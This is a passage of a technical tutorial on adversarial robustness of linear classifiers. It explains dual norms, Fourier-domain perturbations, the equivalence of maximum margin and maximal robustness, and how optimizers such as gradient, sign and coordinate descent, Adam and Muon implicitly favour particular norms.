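# Predicting which adversarial perturbations a classifier resists from the norm in which it maximizes margin

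## Linear classifiers, ways of measuring a perturbation, and the Fourier transform

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier change its answer. Neural networks that label ordinary images accurately remain vulnerable to changes a person would hardly notice. The standard defence, adversarial training, finds damaging perturbations during training and fits the model to them. This multiplies the computation needed and requires choosing in advance how large a perturbation to defend against. Linear classifiers, the simplest kind, can get some robustness from ordinary training. When many linear classifiers fit the same data, ordinary training tends toward a particular one, often the one with the largest margin. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest correctly classified training point, measured in some norm (a rule for measuring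 the size of a vector). Knowing the norm in which training maximizes the margin lets us predict which perturbations the model will resist.

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, applied this principle to linear convolutional networks, which slide filters across the input and add up the results without any non-linearity. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, had proved, under assumptions about convergence, that gradient descent drives a two-layer network of this kind toward weights whose Fourier coefficients have a small total magnitude. Faghri and colleagues concluded that such a network should be as robust as any linear classifier can be to perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are all small. The argument does not imply the same robustness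 to perturbations that are small in every pixel.

### The classifier and the size of a perturbation

An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightnesses of d pixels. A linear classifier has a vector w, with one weight for each pixel, and a constant b. It computes the score w·x + b and outputs +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. The true label y is also +1 or −1, so the output is correct exactly when y(w·x + b) is positive.

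Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, whatever x was. An attacker who faces a linear classifier therefore has one task, which is to push w·δ as far as possible in the wrong direction within some limit on the size of δ. Three limits are common. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. For the vector v = (3, −4, 0, 0) they come to:

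- ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7
- ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5
- ℓ∞: 4

An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by the full limit at once, while an ℓ1 limit caps the total size of the changes across all pixels. The difference is large in high dimensions. Faghri and colleagues use an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, for images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures with 3,072 numbers each. Changing every number by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of 96, while changing a single number by 8/255 gives one that measures 0.03 in all three norms.

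None of these norms matches human perception. Faghri and colleagues cite work arguing that, for any of these norms and any chosen size, some perturbation of that size would lead a person to classify the image differently. A norm is a convenient proxy for "small", and its main advantage is that it allows exact statements.

### The dual norm

Suppose the attacker may choose any δ of size at most 1 in a given norm. The largest change in w·δ that he can cause is the dual norm of w. It measures the weights, whereas the original norm measures perturbations, and each of the three norms above has a simple dual:

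1. With an ℓ∞ limit of 1, the attacker moves every pixel by 1, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score changes by the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1.
2. With an ℓ1 limit of 1, the best use of the whole allowance is the single pixel with the largest absolute weight. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞.
3. With an ℓ2 limit of 1, the best direction is that of w itself, and the score changes by the Euclidean length of w. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

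If the weight vector is v = (3, −4, 0, 0), a perturbation of norm 1 can change the score by at most 7 in the ℓ∞ norm, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ1.

Papers on training usually name a margin after the norm that measures the weights, which can cause confusion. When Gunasekar and colleagues refer to a maximum ℓ1 margin, they mean the score divided by the ℓ1 norm of w. That ratio is the ℓ∞ distance from the input to the decision boundary, so the classifier with the largest "ℓ1 margin" is the one that best resists ℓ∞ perturbations.

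### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of d numbers as a sum of waves. For a signal x with entries x[0] to x[d−1], the coefficient at frequency k is

x̂[k] = (1/√d) · Σ x[m] · exp(−2πi·k·m/d), summing over m = 0, …, d−1.

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave that completes k cycles across the signal, and its angle, or phase, gives the wave's position. The transform loses no information, since a similar formula with the opposite sign in the exponent recovers x. For v = (3, −4, 0, 0) the four coefficients are −0.5, 1.5 + 2i, 3.5 and 1.5 − 2i, with magnitudes 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5.

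The second and fourth coefficients in this example are complex conjugates, as x̂[k] and x̂[d−k] are for any real signal, so they have the same magnitude and opposite phase. The coefficient at frequency zero is always real, and so is the one at d/2 when d is even. An attacker who works in the Fourier domain therefore cannot set all d coefficients independently, because coefficients without this symmetry would produce an image with some pixel values that aren't real numbers.

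With the factor 1/√d in front, the transform also preserves length. The squared magnitudes in the example add up to 0.25 + 6.25 + 12.25 + 6.25 = 25, which is the squared length of v. This is Parseval's identity, and it extends to the dot product of two signals, so w·δ equals the sum over k of ŵ[k] times the conjugate of δ̂[k]. The Euclidean length of a perturbation is therefore the same in pixels and in frequencies, while other norms can give different numbers.

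Two of those matter for the prediction. The Fourier-ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the magnitude of its largest Fourier coefficient, 3.5 for v. The Fourier-ℓ1 norm is the sum of the magnitudes, 9 for v. Faghri and colleagues prove that the two norms are dual, which follows from Parseval's identity. If no coefficient of δ exceeds 1 in magnitude, w·δ is at most the sum of the magnitudes of w's coefficients. The attacker reaches that sum by giving every coefficient of δ magnitude 1 and the phase of the matching coefficient of w. The coefficients of w have the mirror symmetry, so the resulting δ is real. For the weights (3, −4, 0, 0), δ is (0.6, −1.8, −0.6, −0.2), which changes the score by 1.8 + 7.2 = 9.

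Software often scales the transform differently. NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, leaves the forward transform unscaled by default and applies 1/√d in both directions only with the option "ortho". Under the default, every coefficient of v doubles, and the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm of v is 7. For one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image the factor is 32, so a perturbation with norm 0.5 under the 1/√d scaling has norm 16 under NumPy's default. Published radii in a Fourier norm are therefore comparable only if they use the same scaling. All Fourier norms below use the factor 1/√d, as both groups of researchers do. Gunasekar and colleagues also put this factor into their convolutions, so that the transform turns convolution into coefficient-by-coefficient multiplication with no extra constants.

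Their theory treats one-dimensional signals. For images, the transform runs over both rows and columns, d is the number of pixels, and the identities above hold unchanged.

### A bright pixel and a cosine

Two extreme signals with d = 64 show how differently the norms rank perturbations. The first is zero everywhere except for one pixel of height 1. Each of its 64 Fourier coefficients has magnitude 1/√64 = 0.125, and the pixel's position affects only their phases. The second is a cosine that completes one cycle over the 64 pixels, with amplitude 0.177 so that its Euclidean length is also 1. Its only nonzero coefficients are the mirror pair at frequencies 1 and 63, each with magnitude 0.707.

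| Norm | Single bright pixel | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 7.20 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.177 |
| Fourier-ℓ1 | 8 | 1.41 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | 0.125 | 0.707 |

A limit on the largest Fourier coefficient therefore allows a much larger change to a single pixel than to a cosine's amplitude. At a Fourier-ℓ∞ limit of 0.125, the attacker may change one pixel by 1 but may add a cosine with an amplitude of only 1/32. Under a spatial ℓ∞ limit of 0.177, the attacker may add a cosine with an amplitude of 0.177 but may change a single pixel by only that amount, which is less than a fifth of the change allowed under the Fourier limit.

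The doctoral thesis *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that perturbations sparse in pixels can be dense in the Fourier domain. For any non-zero signal, the number of non-zero pixels multiplied by the number of non-zero Fourier coefficients is at least d. A signal with one non-zero pixel must therefore use every frequency, and a signal with two non-zero frequencies must spread over at least half of the pixels. The same bound applies to weights, so a classifier whose weights are non-zero at only a few frequencies must use a large part of the image.

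### Separability, radii and the robustness profile

A dataset is linearly separable if some w and b give every training point a score of the right sign, so that yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0 for all i. This is easy to satisfy when inputs have more dimensions than there are training points. If the points are linearly independent, some w satisfies w·xᵢ = yᵢ for all i, whatever the labels. A separable dataset has infinitely many linear classifiers with perfect training accuracy, and they can differ widely in how much perturbation they tolerate.

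The robust radius of a classifier at a point is the size, in a given norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction there. For a linear classifier, this is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of w, which is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the score. The robust radius of the whole classifier is the smallest of these values over the training set, so a single point near the decision boundary makes it small.

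The best radius is the largest robust radius that any linear classifier can reach on the data in that norm, and a classifier that reaches it is maximally robust. Faghri and colleagues take this idea from a book on robust optimization by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski. Unlike adversarial training, this approach doesn't need the perturbation size as an input, because the size is part of the solution. However, the data must be linearly separable, because otherwise no linear classifier gets every training point right even before an attack.

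A classifier's radius in one norm gives an incomplete picture of its robustness. Its robustness profile lists its radii in several norms, each also given as a fraction of the largest possible radius in that norm. For example, a training set might consist of the point (1, −1, 0, 0) with label +1 and its negative with label −1. The largest possible radius in any norm is then half the distance between the points in that norm, because the midpoint cannot belong to both classes. With b = 0, both weight vectors below classify the two points correctly.

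| Norm of the perturbation | Best radius | w = (3, −4, 0, 0) | w = (1, −1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) | 0.50 (50%) |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 | 1.40 (99%) | 1.00 (71%) |
| ℓ1 | 2.00 | 1.75 (88%) | 2.00 (100%) |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | 1.00 | 0.78 (78%) | 1.00 (100%) |

The second classifier puts all its weight on one frequency, the highest that four pixels can represent. It is maximally robust in Fourier-ℓ∞ and in ℓ1, but its ℓ∞ radius is half the best possible. We compare shares of the best radius because the radii themselves, such as 1.75 in ℓ1 and 0.78 in Fourier-ℓ∞, are in different units. Rescaling the Fourier transform doesn't change the shares, because it multiplies a classifier's radius and the best radius by the same factor.

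Maximally robust classifiers need not be unique, as Faghri and colleagues note. In the example, the weights (3, −4, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) both reach the best ℓ∞ radius, but the second also reaches the best radius in ℓ2 and ℓ1. When several classifiers tie in one norm, a guarantee in that norm does not determine how robust each is in the others.

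## Why margin in one norm is robustness in the dual norm

For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra give the robust radius at a point. On separable data, finding the most robust classifier then reduces to finding weights with a small dual norm. Both results hold for every norm, but the Fourier case needs one extra check because the worst perturbation must be an image with real pixel values.

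### The worst perturbation and the distance to the boundary

Let ‖δ‖ be the size of a perturbation in the norm that limits the attacker, and let ‖w‖′ be the dual norm of the weights. The score multiplied by the true label, y(w·x + b), is the signed score. A perturbation δ adds y(w·δ) to it, so the attacker looks for the most negative value of y(w·δ) among perturbations of size at most ε. That value is −ε‖w‖′, for two reasons:

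1. No perturbation lowers the signed score further. By definition, a perturbation of size 1 changes w·δ by at most ‖w‖′, and a perturbation of size t is t times one of size 1. Hence |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖′·‖δ‖ for every δ. Mangasarian (2003), in *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming*, uses this under the name of the generalized Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
2. Some perturbation lowers it by exactly this much. The perturbations of size at most 1 form a closed and bounded set, so some u in that set attains the maximum, w·u = ‖w‖′. The choice δ = −yεu then lowers the signed score by ε‖w‖′.

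The drop and the direction are the same for every input, except that the direction's sign depends on the label. An attacker who has found u for a linear classifier can therefore reuse it on every image. This does not hold for a classifier with a curved boundary, because its response to δ depends on x.

The signed score reaches zero when ε‖w‖′ equals its starting value. The robust radius at a correctly classified point is therefore

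r = y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖′.

A perturbation of this size puts the input on the decision boundary, and the attacker needs slightly more to change the label. This size is also the distance from x to the boundary. For any boundary point p, w·p + b = 0, so |w·x + b| = |w·(x − p)| ≤ ‖w‖′·‖x − p‖, and p is at least r away from x. The point x − y·r·u is on the boundary and exactly r away from x.

The formula predates work on adversarial examples. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, derived a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm and used it to place planes between two sets of points.

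Take again the weights (3, −4, 0, 0) with b = 0, and the input (1, −1, 0, 0) with label +1. The signed score is 7, and the nearest boundary point is different for each norm.

| Norm of the perturbation | Direction u | Radius | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 7/7 = 1.00 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0) | 7/5 = 1.40 | (0.16, 0.12, 0, 0) |
| ℓ1 | (0, −1, 0, 0) | 7/4 = 1.75 | (1, 0.75, 0, 0) |
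| Fourier-ℓ∞ | (0.6, −1.8, −0.6, −0.2) | 7/9 = 0.78 | (0.53, 0.40, 0.47, 0.16) |

The Fourier direction changes the last two pixels even though their weights are zero. Those changes don't affect the score, but they let the attacker change the first two pixels more without exceeding the limit at any frequency.

The formula also simplifies adversarial training of a linear classifier. The worst-case loss at a point is exactly the ordinary loss with the signed score lowered by ε‖w‖′, so training doesn't require a search for a damaging perturbation.

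### Three problems with the same solution

Now suppose that the training set is linearly separable and contains both labels. Let m be the smallest signed score in the set. The robust radius of the whole classifier is then m/‖w‖′. Faghri and colleagues state a lemma, which they credit to Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski's *Robust Optimization*, that three problems are equivalent:

- **Maximally robust classifier:** find the w and b for which every training point keeps its correct label under all perturbations up to the largest possible size ε.
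- **Maximum margin:** among classifiers with ‖w‖′ ≤ 1, find one with the largest m.
- **Minimum norm:** among classifiers whose signed scores are all at least 1, find one with the smallest ‖w‖′.

The proof uses rescaling. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change the boundary or any prediction. It multiplies m and ‖w‖′ by that number, so the radius m/‖w‖′ stays the same. Each problem therefore fixes a different scale for the same classifier. The weights cannot all be zero, because the score would then equal b everywhere and the classifier would mislabel one of the two classes.

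Let R be the best radius. Dividing the most robust classifier's w and b by ‖w‖′ gives a classifier with dual norm 1 and smallest signed score m = R. For any classifier with ‖w‖′ ≤ 1, m equals its radius times ‖w‖′, which is at most R. The largest possible m is therefore R, and only a maximally robust classifier scaled to dual norm 1 reaches it.

To get to the minimum norm, we divide w and b by m instead, which makes the smallest signed score 1 and the dual norm 1/R. Any other classifier with signed scores of at least 1 has a dual norm equal to its own m divided by its radius. This is at least 1/R, because its m is at least 1 and its radius is at most R. The smallest possible norm is thus 1/R, and only a maximally robust classifier with m = 1 reaches it. If w solves the minimum-norm problem, the best radius is therefore 1/‖w‖′.

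Faghri and colleagues prove the lemma in a slightly different order, first replacing "for every perturbation" with the worst perturbation and then changing variables. Just after the lemma, they define the margin by dividing by ‖w‖, but the proof requires the dual norm there.

Geometrically, the minimum-norm problem finds the widest strip between the planes where the score equals +1 and −1, with no training points inside. Mangasarian notes that the strip's width in any norm is 2/‖w‖′, so shrinking the dual norm of the weights widens the strip. With ℓ2, this is the ordinary support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes.

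In practice, people usually solve the minimum-norm problem because it contains neither ε nor δ. Its objective is convex and its constraints are linear in w and b, so standard software can find the exact optimum when the dataset is small enough. The problem is a linear program for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of the weights and a quadratic program for the ℓ2 norm.

### The best radius as a distance between classes

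The best radius can also be described without a classifier. Yu (2021) shows in the lecture notes *Support Vector Machines (SVM)* that it is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes, measured in the perturbation norm. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

For one direction of the proof, let p be any point in the hull of the positive points and q any point in the hull of the negative points. The score of an average is the average of the scores, so the score is at least m at p and at most −m at q. Subtracting gives 2m ≤ w·(p − q) ≤ ‖w‖′·‖p − q‖, so the radius m/‖w‖′ is at most half of ‖p − q‖. For the other direction, Yu shows that some classifier attains this bound for the closest pair.

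Two bounds let us check whether a linear classifier is maximally robust. The best radius is at least the classifier's own radius, and at most half the distance between any point p in one class's convex hull and any point q in the other's. If the two bounds are equal, the classifier and the pair are both optimal. Even the maximally robust linear classifier has a tiny radius when the hulls nearly touch.

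### Four norms, four classifiers

A training set with one point per class is enough to show that maximizing margin in different norms can give different weights. Let the point (4, 2, 1, −1) have label +1 and its negative have label −1. Each class's convex hull is a single point, so the best radius in any norm is the norm of (4, 2, 1, −1). The Fourier coefficients of this point have magnitudes 3, 2.12, 2 and 2.12.

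With b = 0, minimizing each dual norm subject to a signed score of at least 1 gives four different weight vectors:

- The smallest ℓ1 norm belongs to (1, 0, 0, 0)/4, which uses only the pixel with the largest value.
- The smallest ℓ2 norm belongs to (4, 2, 1, −1)/22, which is proportional to the input.
- The smallest ℓ∞ norm belongs to (1, 1, 1, −1)/8, whose weights all have the same absolute value.
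- The smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm belongs to (1, 1, 1, 1)/6, which uses only frequency zero, where the input has its largest coefficient.

All four classify both points correctly with a signed score of exactly 1. Their robustness profiles differ a good deal.

| Norm of the perturbation | Best radius | Smallest ℓ1 | Smallest ℓ2 | Smallest ℓ∞ | Smallest Fourier-ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4.00 | 4.00 (100%) | 2.75 (69%) | 2.00 (50%) | 1.50 (38%) |
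| ℓ2 | 4.69 | 4.00 (85%) | 4.69 (100%) | 4.00 (85%) | 3.00 (64%) |
| ℓ1 | 8.00 | 4.00 (50%) | 5.50 (69%) | 8.00 (100%) | 6.00 (75%) |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | 3.00 | 2.00 (67%) | 2.38 (79%) | 2.00 (67%) | 3.00 (100%) |

Each classifier reaches 100% only against perturbations whose norm is dual to the one it minimizes. The classifier in the last column, the one that matters for convolutional networks, responds only to average brightness, so an attacker can defeat it by darkening every pixel by 1.5. This perturbation has a Fourier-ℓ∞ norm of 3, the most any linear classifier can withstand on these data, but its ℓ∞ norm is only 1.5. The classifier in the first column withstands any change of less than 4 per pixel.

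### The worst perturbation in the Fourier domain

For Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, the dual norm in the general argument is the Fourier-ℓ1 norm. By Parseval's identity, w·δ is a sum with one term per frequency, ŵ[k] times the conjugate of δ̂[k]. To lower the signed score as far as possible, the attacker needs every term to be real, as large as the limit allows, and opposite in sign to the label. This fixes the perturbation at every frequency where ŵ[k] isn't zero:

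δ̂[k] = −y · ε · ŵ[k] / |ŵ[k]|.

Each term then contributes −yε|ŵ[k]| to w·δ, and the signed score falls by exactly ε times the Fourier-ℓ1 norm.

In their proof of the duality, Faghri and colleagues write the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w as the largest value of |w·δ| over all complex vectors δ whose Fourier coefficients have magnitude at most 1. An attacker limited to real pixel values has fewer perturbations to choose from, so this step alone doesn't show that the attacker can reach the same maximum. Their derivation of the attack uses conjugate symmetry to show this.

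The coefficients ŵ[k] and ŵ[d−k] are conjugates with the same magnitude. Dividing both by that magnitude and multiplying both by the real number −yε keeps them conjugate, so δ̂[d−k] is the conjugate of δ̂[k]. In the inverse transform the imaginary parts of each such pair cancel. At frequency zero, and at d/2 when d is even, ŵ[k] is real and the quotient is simply +1 or −1. Written out in pixels, the perturbation is a sum of cosines with equal amplitudes:

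δ[m] = −y · (ε/√d) · Σ cos(2πkm/d + θ[k]), summing over k = 0, …, d−1,

where θ[k] is the phase of ŵ[k]. The worst complex perturbation is thus already a real image, and the restriction to real images costs the attacker nothing.

Code that computes this perturbation should skip any frequency where ŵ[k] is zero, because the phase is undefined there and the code would divide by zero. Such a frequency has no effect on the score, so skipping it does not weaken the attack. The code also has to use the phase of ŵ[k], not of its conjugate, because the conjugate phases produce the right pattern in reverse order around the circle of pixels. For the weights (3, −4, 0, 0) and a limit of 1, the correct perturbation changes the score by 9, but the reversed one, (0.6, −0.2, −0.6, −1.8), changes it by only 2.6.

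The phase of ŵ[k] has the same role here as the sign of a weight in the attack under an ℓ∞ limit. If all the weights and coefficients of w are nonzero, the worst perturbations under the two limits both have Euclidean length ε√d.

Faghri and colleagues turn the formula into an attack on any differentiable classifier by replacing the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a linear classifier, that gradient is w multiplied by a number whose sign is opposite to the label's, so a single step of the attack produces the exact worst perturbation. The limit can also differ between frequencies, as long as mirrored frequencies share the same limit. If the limit at frequency k is ε[k], the signed score falls by the sum of ε[k]·|ŵ[k]|. Setting ε[k] to zero outside a chosen band limits the attack to only low or only high frequencies, and such an attack has no effect on a linear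 classifier with no weight in that band.

By the three-way equivalence, a classifier on separable data is maximally robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations if it has the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm among those with signed scores of at least 1. Gunasekar and colleagues linked this minimization to two-layer linear convolutional networks.

### What the radius formula and the optimality claim require

The radius formula holds for any linear classifier, however its weights were chosen, and at any input, including test images. At a misclassified point the ratio is negative, and its absolute value is the distance the input would have to move to get the correct label. Computing a robustness profile for a trained linear network therefore requires the combined weight vector w, the scores, and one division per point and norm, but no attack or search.

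To claim that a classifier is maximally robust, we also need the data to be separable and the classifier to solve the maximum-margin problem in the matching norm. Whether it solves that problem depends on the training procedure and the network's architecture. For inseparable data, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved a related equivalence between penalizing a norm of the weights and guarding against perturbations whose total size across all training points is bounded.

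A classifier that nearly maximizes the margin is nearly as robust as possible in the corresponding norm. If classifiers are scaled so that their smallest signed score is 1, a classifier's share of the best radius is the minimum dual norm divided by the dual norm of its weights. For example, weights with a Fourier-ℓ1 norm 10% above the minimum still give 91% of the best Fourier-ℓ∞ radius. This does not determine the classifier's share of the best radius in other norms.

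The linear convolutional networks in question have no constant b. The proof of the equivalence still works if every classifier must have b = 0, because rescaling leaves b at zero. But "maximally robust" then means the most robust among classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and that classifier can be far less robust than the best overall. For example, with a single pixel, a negative example at 1 and a positive example at 3, the boundary at 2 gives a radius of 1, but a boundary at the origin doesn't separate the two. Faghri and colleagues suggest adding a constant input to stand in for b, or subtracting the mean from the data before training. A constant input makes b one of the weights, so b counts toward the norm that training keeps small, and the resulting classifier may differ from the one that is most robust when b is free.

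## How training comes to maximize a particular margin

The losses that ordinary training minimizes contain no term for the size of the weights, but on separable data training still tends toward a classifier with a small norm because these losses have no minimum at any finite weights. Which norm ends up small depends on the optimizer and on how the network's layers combine into w. In this section b = 0, and "best radius" means the best among classifiers with b = 0.

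### Weights that grow without limit

The exponential loss of a training point with signed score s is exp(−s). Let L be the average loss over the n training points. If w classifies every point correctly, doubling w doubles every score and lowers L. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that lowers L fastest, therefore never reaches a final w. The weights keep growing, but their direction can converge, and predictions and robust radii depend only on that direction.

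As the weights grow, the points with the smallest scores dominate the loss. A point whose score is 10 higher than another's contributes about 22,000 times less. If m is the smallest signed score, then

m ≤ −log L ≤ m + log n,

an inequality that Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, use to follow the margin during training. Once m is much larger than log n, lowering the loss and raising the smallest score are almost the same task. Among weights of a given large norm, those with the largest margin then have nearly the lowest loss.

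Training a linear classifier by gradient descent maximizes its margin in the Euclidean norm. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that, from any starting point and on any linearly separable dataset, the weights converge in direction to those of the ordinary support vector machine. Their result also covers the logistic loss, which has the same tail as the exponential loss and is more common in practice.

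### The norm of the steps becomes the norm of the weights

Gradient descent lowers the loss as fast as possible per unit of Euclidean distance. Steepest descent generalizes it to any norm. Among all moves of size 1 in the chosen norm, it picks one that lowers the loss fastest:

- In the ℓ2 norm, the best move is directly against the gradient, which gives gradient descent.
- In the ℓ1 norm, the best move spends the whole allowance on the weight with the largest gradient. This is coordinate descent.
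- In the ℓ∞ norm, every weight can move by the full amount at once, so each moves equally far, against the sign of its gradient. This is sign gradient descent.

*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) explains that normalized steepest descent takes steps of unit norm before applying the step size, while plain steepest descent also multiplies each step by the dual norm of the gradient. The plain steps shrink as the loss falls, which affects the speed of convergence.

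A short argument shows why the norm that measures the training steps also measures the weights in the margin. Let R be the largest perturbation radius, measured in the dual of the step norm, that any classifier can resist on all the training points. Some classifier w* of norm 1 then gives every training point a signed score of at least R. Moving the weights in the direction w* lowers the loss L at a rate of at least R·L per unit of distance, because each point's loss falls at a rate equal to its current value times its score under w*. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least this fast, so log L falls by at least R per unit of distance.

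Suppose training starts from zero weights, where L = 1, and takes very small steps. After a total distance S, −log L is at least R·S, so the smallest signed score is at least R·S − log n. The norm of the weights is at most S, since the weights cannot be further from the start than the distance they travelled. Hence, once R·S exceeds log n,

robust radius ≥ R − (log n)/S.

The distance S grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, so the radius converges to R.

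In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018), the four researchers behind the convolutional theorem proved the corresponding result for steps of finite size. It holds for the exponential loss, any norm, any starting point and any separable dataset, provided that the steps stay below a known bound. The margin converges to the largest possible one, and if only one classifier attains it, the weights converge to that classifier in direction. Faghri and colleagues combine this theorem with the equivalence between large margins and robustness to get their Corollary 1:

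| Method | Norm of the weights it makes small | Perturbations it resists best |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |
| Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |

In the earlier training set, (4, 2, 1, −1) is labelled +1 and its negative is labelled −1, so the negative gradient always points along (4, 2, 1, −1). Starting from zero, gradient descent moves in that direction, coordinate descent changes only the first weight, and sign gradient descent moves along (1, 1, 1, −1). These are the directions of the minimum-norm classifiers for ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, respectively, in the table of four classifiers above. None of the three methods finds the fourth classifier, which has the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm, when it trains a linear classifier directly.

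### Mini-batches, momentum, Adam and Muon

In practice, training usually computes each gradient on a small random batch. Plain gradient descent still converges to the maximum ℓ2 margin when the steps are small enough, according to earlier proofs cited in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026). Sign gradient descent is more sensitive to batching, because the average of the signs of several batch gradients can differ from the sign of their average.

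Li and colleagues give an example with two points. In the notation used here, (1, −ε) has label +1 and (ε, −1) has label −1, with ε between 0 and 1. The weights (1, 1) classify both correctly, and sign gradient descent on the full dataset would also classify both correctly. With batches of one point, however, a sign step on the first point moves the weights along (1, −1), and a step on the second moves them along (−1, 1). Weights that start at zero therefore always have the form c·(1, −1), which gives the two points signed scores of c(1 + ε) and −c(1 + ε). These are never both positive, so training in batches of one point never classifies both correctly, for any sequence of step sizes.

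Momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones, brings back much of the full-batch behaviour. Li and colleagues prove that the margin then reaches at least a value ρ below the maximum γ:

ρ = γ − 2(1 − β)·k(k² − 1)·B.

Here β is the share of the old average kept at each step, k is the number of batches in one pass through the data, and B is a bound on the ℓ1 norm of the inputs. Since γ is at most 2B, the guarantee with ten batches is vacuous unless β exceeds about 0.999. The guarantee is conservative, since normalized gradient descent with β = 0.99 came close to the maximum margin in their ten-batch experiment on 200 synthetic points in ten classes. They also prove that variance reduction, which corrects the updates using a full gradient computed once per pass, recovers the exact full-batch margin for any batch size, but their bounds on its speed are worse.

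These results matter because popular optimizers resemble steepest descent in particular norms. Adam, for example, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and often behaves like sign gradient descent. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that Adam, in linear logistic regression, converges to the classifier that maximizes the margin when the weights are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. By duality, that classifier is maximally robust to ℓ1 perturbations. Baek and colleagues showed in 2025 that the result does not hold for every batch size, because Adam can converge to a different solution when training uses one example at a time.

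Muon, a newer optimizer, is steepest descent with momentum in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of a weight matrix. A 2025 result by Fan and colleagues on margin maximization covers full-batch Muon for linear classifiers with several classes, and Li and colleagues extend it to mini-batches. With two classes and a single weight vector, the matrix has one row, so its spectral norm is its Euclidean length. Muon, like gradient descent, then favors robustness to ℓ2 perturbations.

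Batches of a single example can also change which features of the data determine the classifier. Li and colleagues studied data in which each class has its own coordinate and examples differ in scale. Sign and normalized gradient descent, without momentum, converged to weights that depended on the number of examples in each class but not on their scale. A maximum-margin classifier instead depends on the scale of the examples nearest the boundary, regardless of how many others there are. The optimizer's norm is therefore enough to predict the robustness profile only if the batches, momentum and step sizes also meet the theorem's conditions.

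### A vanishing penalty

Training can also target a norm explicitly by minimizing L + λ‖w‖. As λ shrinks to zero, the weights grow. A classifier with large norm N and robust radius r has a loss of about exp(−N·r), so the solution must have nearly the largest possible radius. Saharon Rosset, Ji Zhu and Trevor Hastie proved in 2004 that the direction of the solutions converges to a maximum-margin classifier. Faghri and colleagues observe that the proof requires only that the norm be convex, and their Corollary 3 restates the result as robustness to perturbations in the dual norm.

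Adding a penalty and shrinking its coefficient toward zero is the easiest route to adapt, since it works with any norm and any optimizer that finds the minimum. With a Fourier-ℓ1 penalty, an ordinary linear classifier converges to the same maximally robust classifier that the theory predicts for a two-layer convolutional network, when that classifier is unique. However, the coefficient has to be very small, and Faghri and colleagues report that numerical errors prevented them from using the smallest values.

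### Why two convolutional layers favour few frequencies

A two-layer linear convolutional network has a filter u, as wide as the input, and a final layer v. The network slides u around the circle of pixels and then takes the dot product of the result with v. Its output equals w·x for the combined weights

w[m] = (1/√d) · Σ u[j] · v[m−j], summing over j = 0, …, d−1,

where positions wrap around. The Fourier transform turns this sum into a product at each frequency:

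ŵ[k] = û[k] · v̂[k].

Any w can be factored this way, so the network can represent exactly the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model. Training differs because gradient descent changes u and v, and a short step in u and v can be a long or short step in w.

Multiplying both layers by c multiplies the output by c², so here too the loss has no minimum at finite weights on separable data. Gunasekar and colleagues prove, under convergence assumptions like those listed below, that the direction of the layers' weights satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² while giving every training point a signed score of at least 1. Which w this favours depends on the smallest ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² that can produce each w.

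Consider one frequency, where |û[k]|·|v̂[k]| must equal |ŵ[k]|. The cost at that frequency is

|û[k]|² + |v̂[k]|² = (|û[k]| − |v̂[k]|)² + 2|ŵ[k]|.

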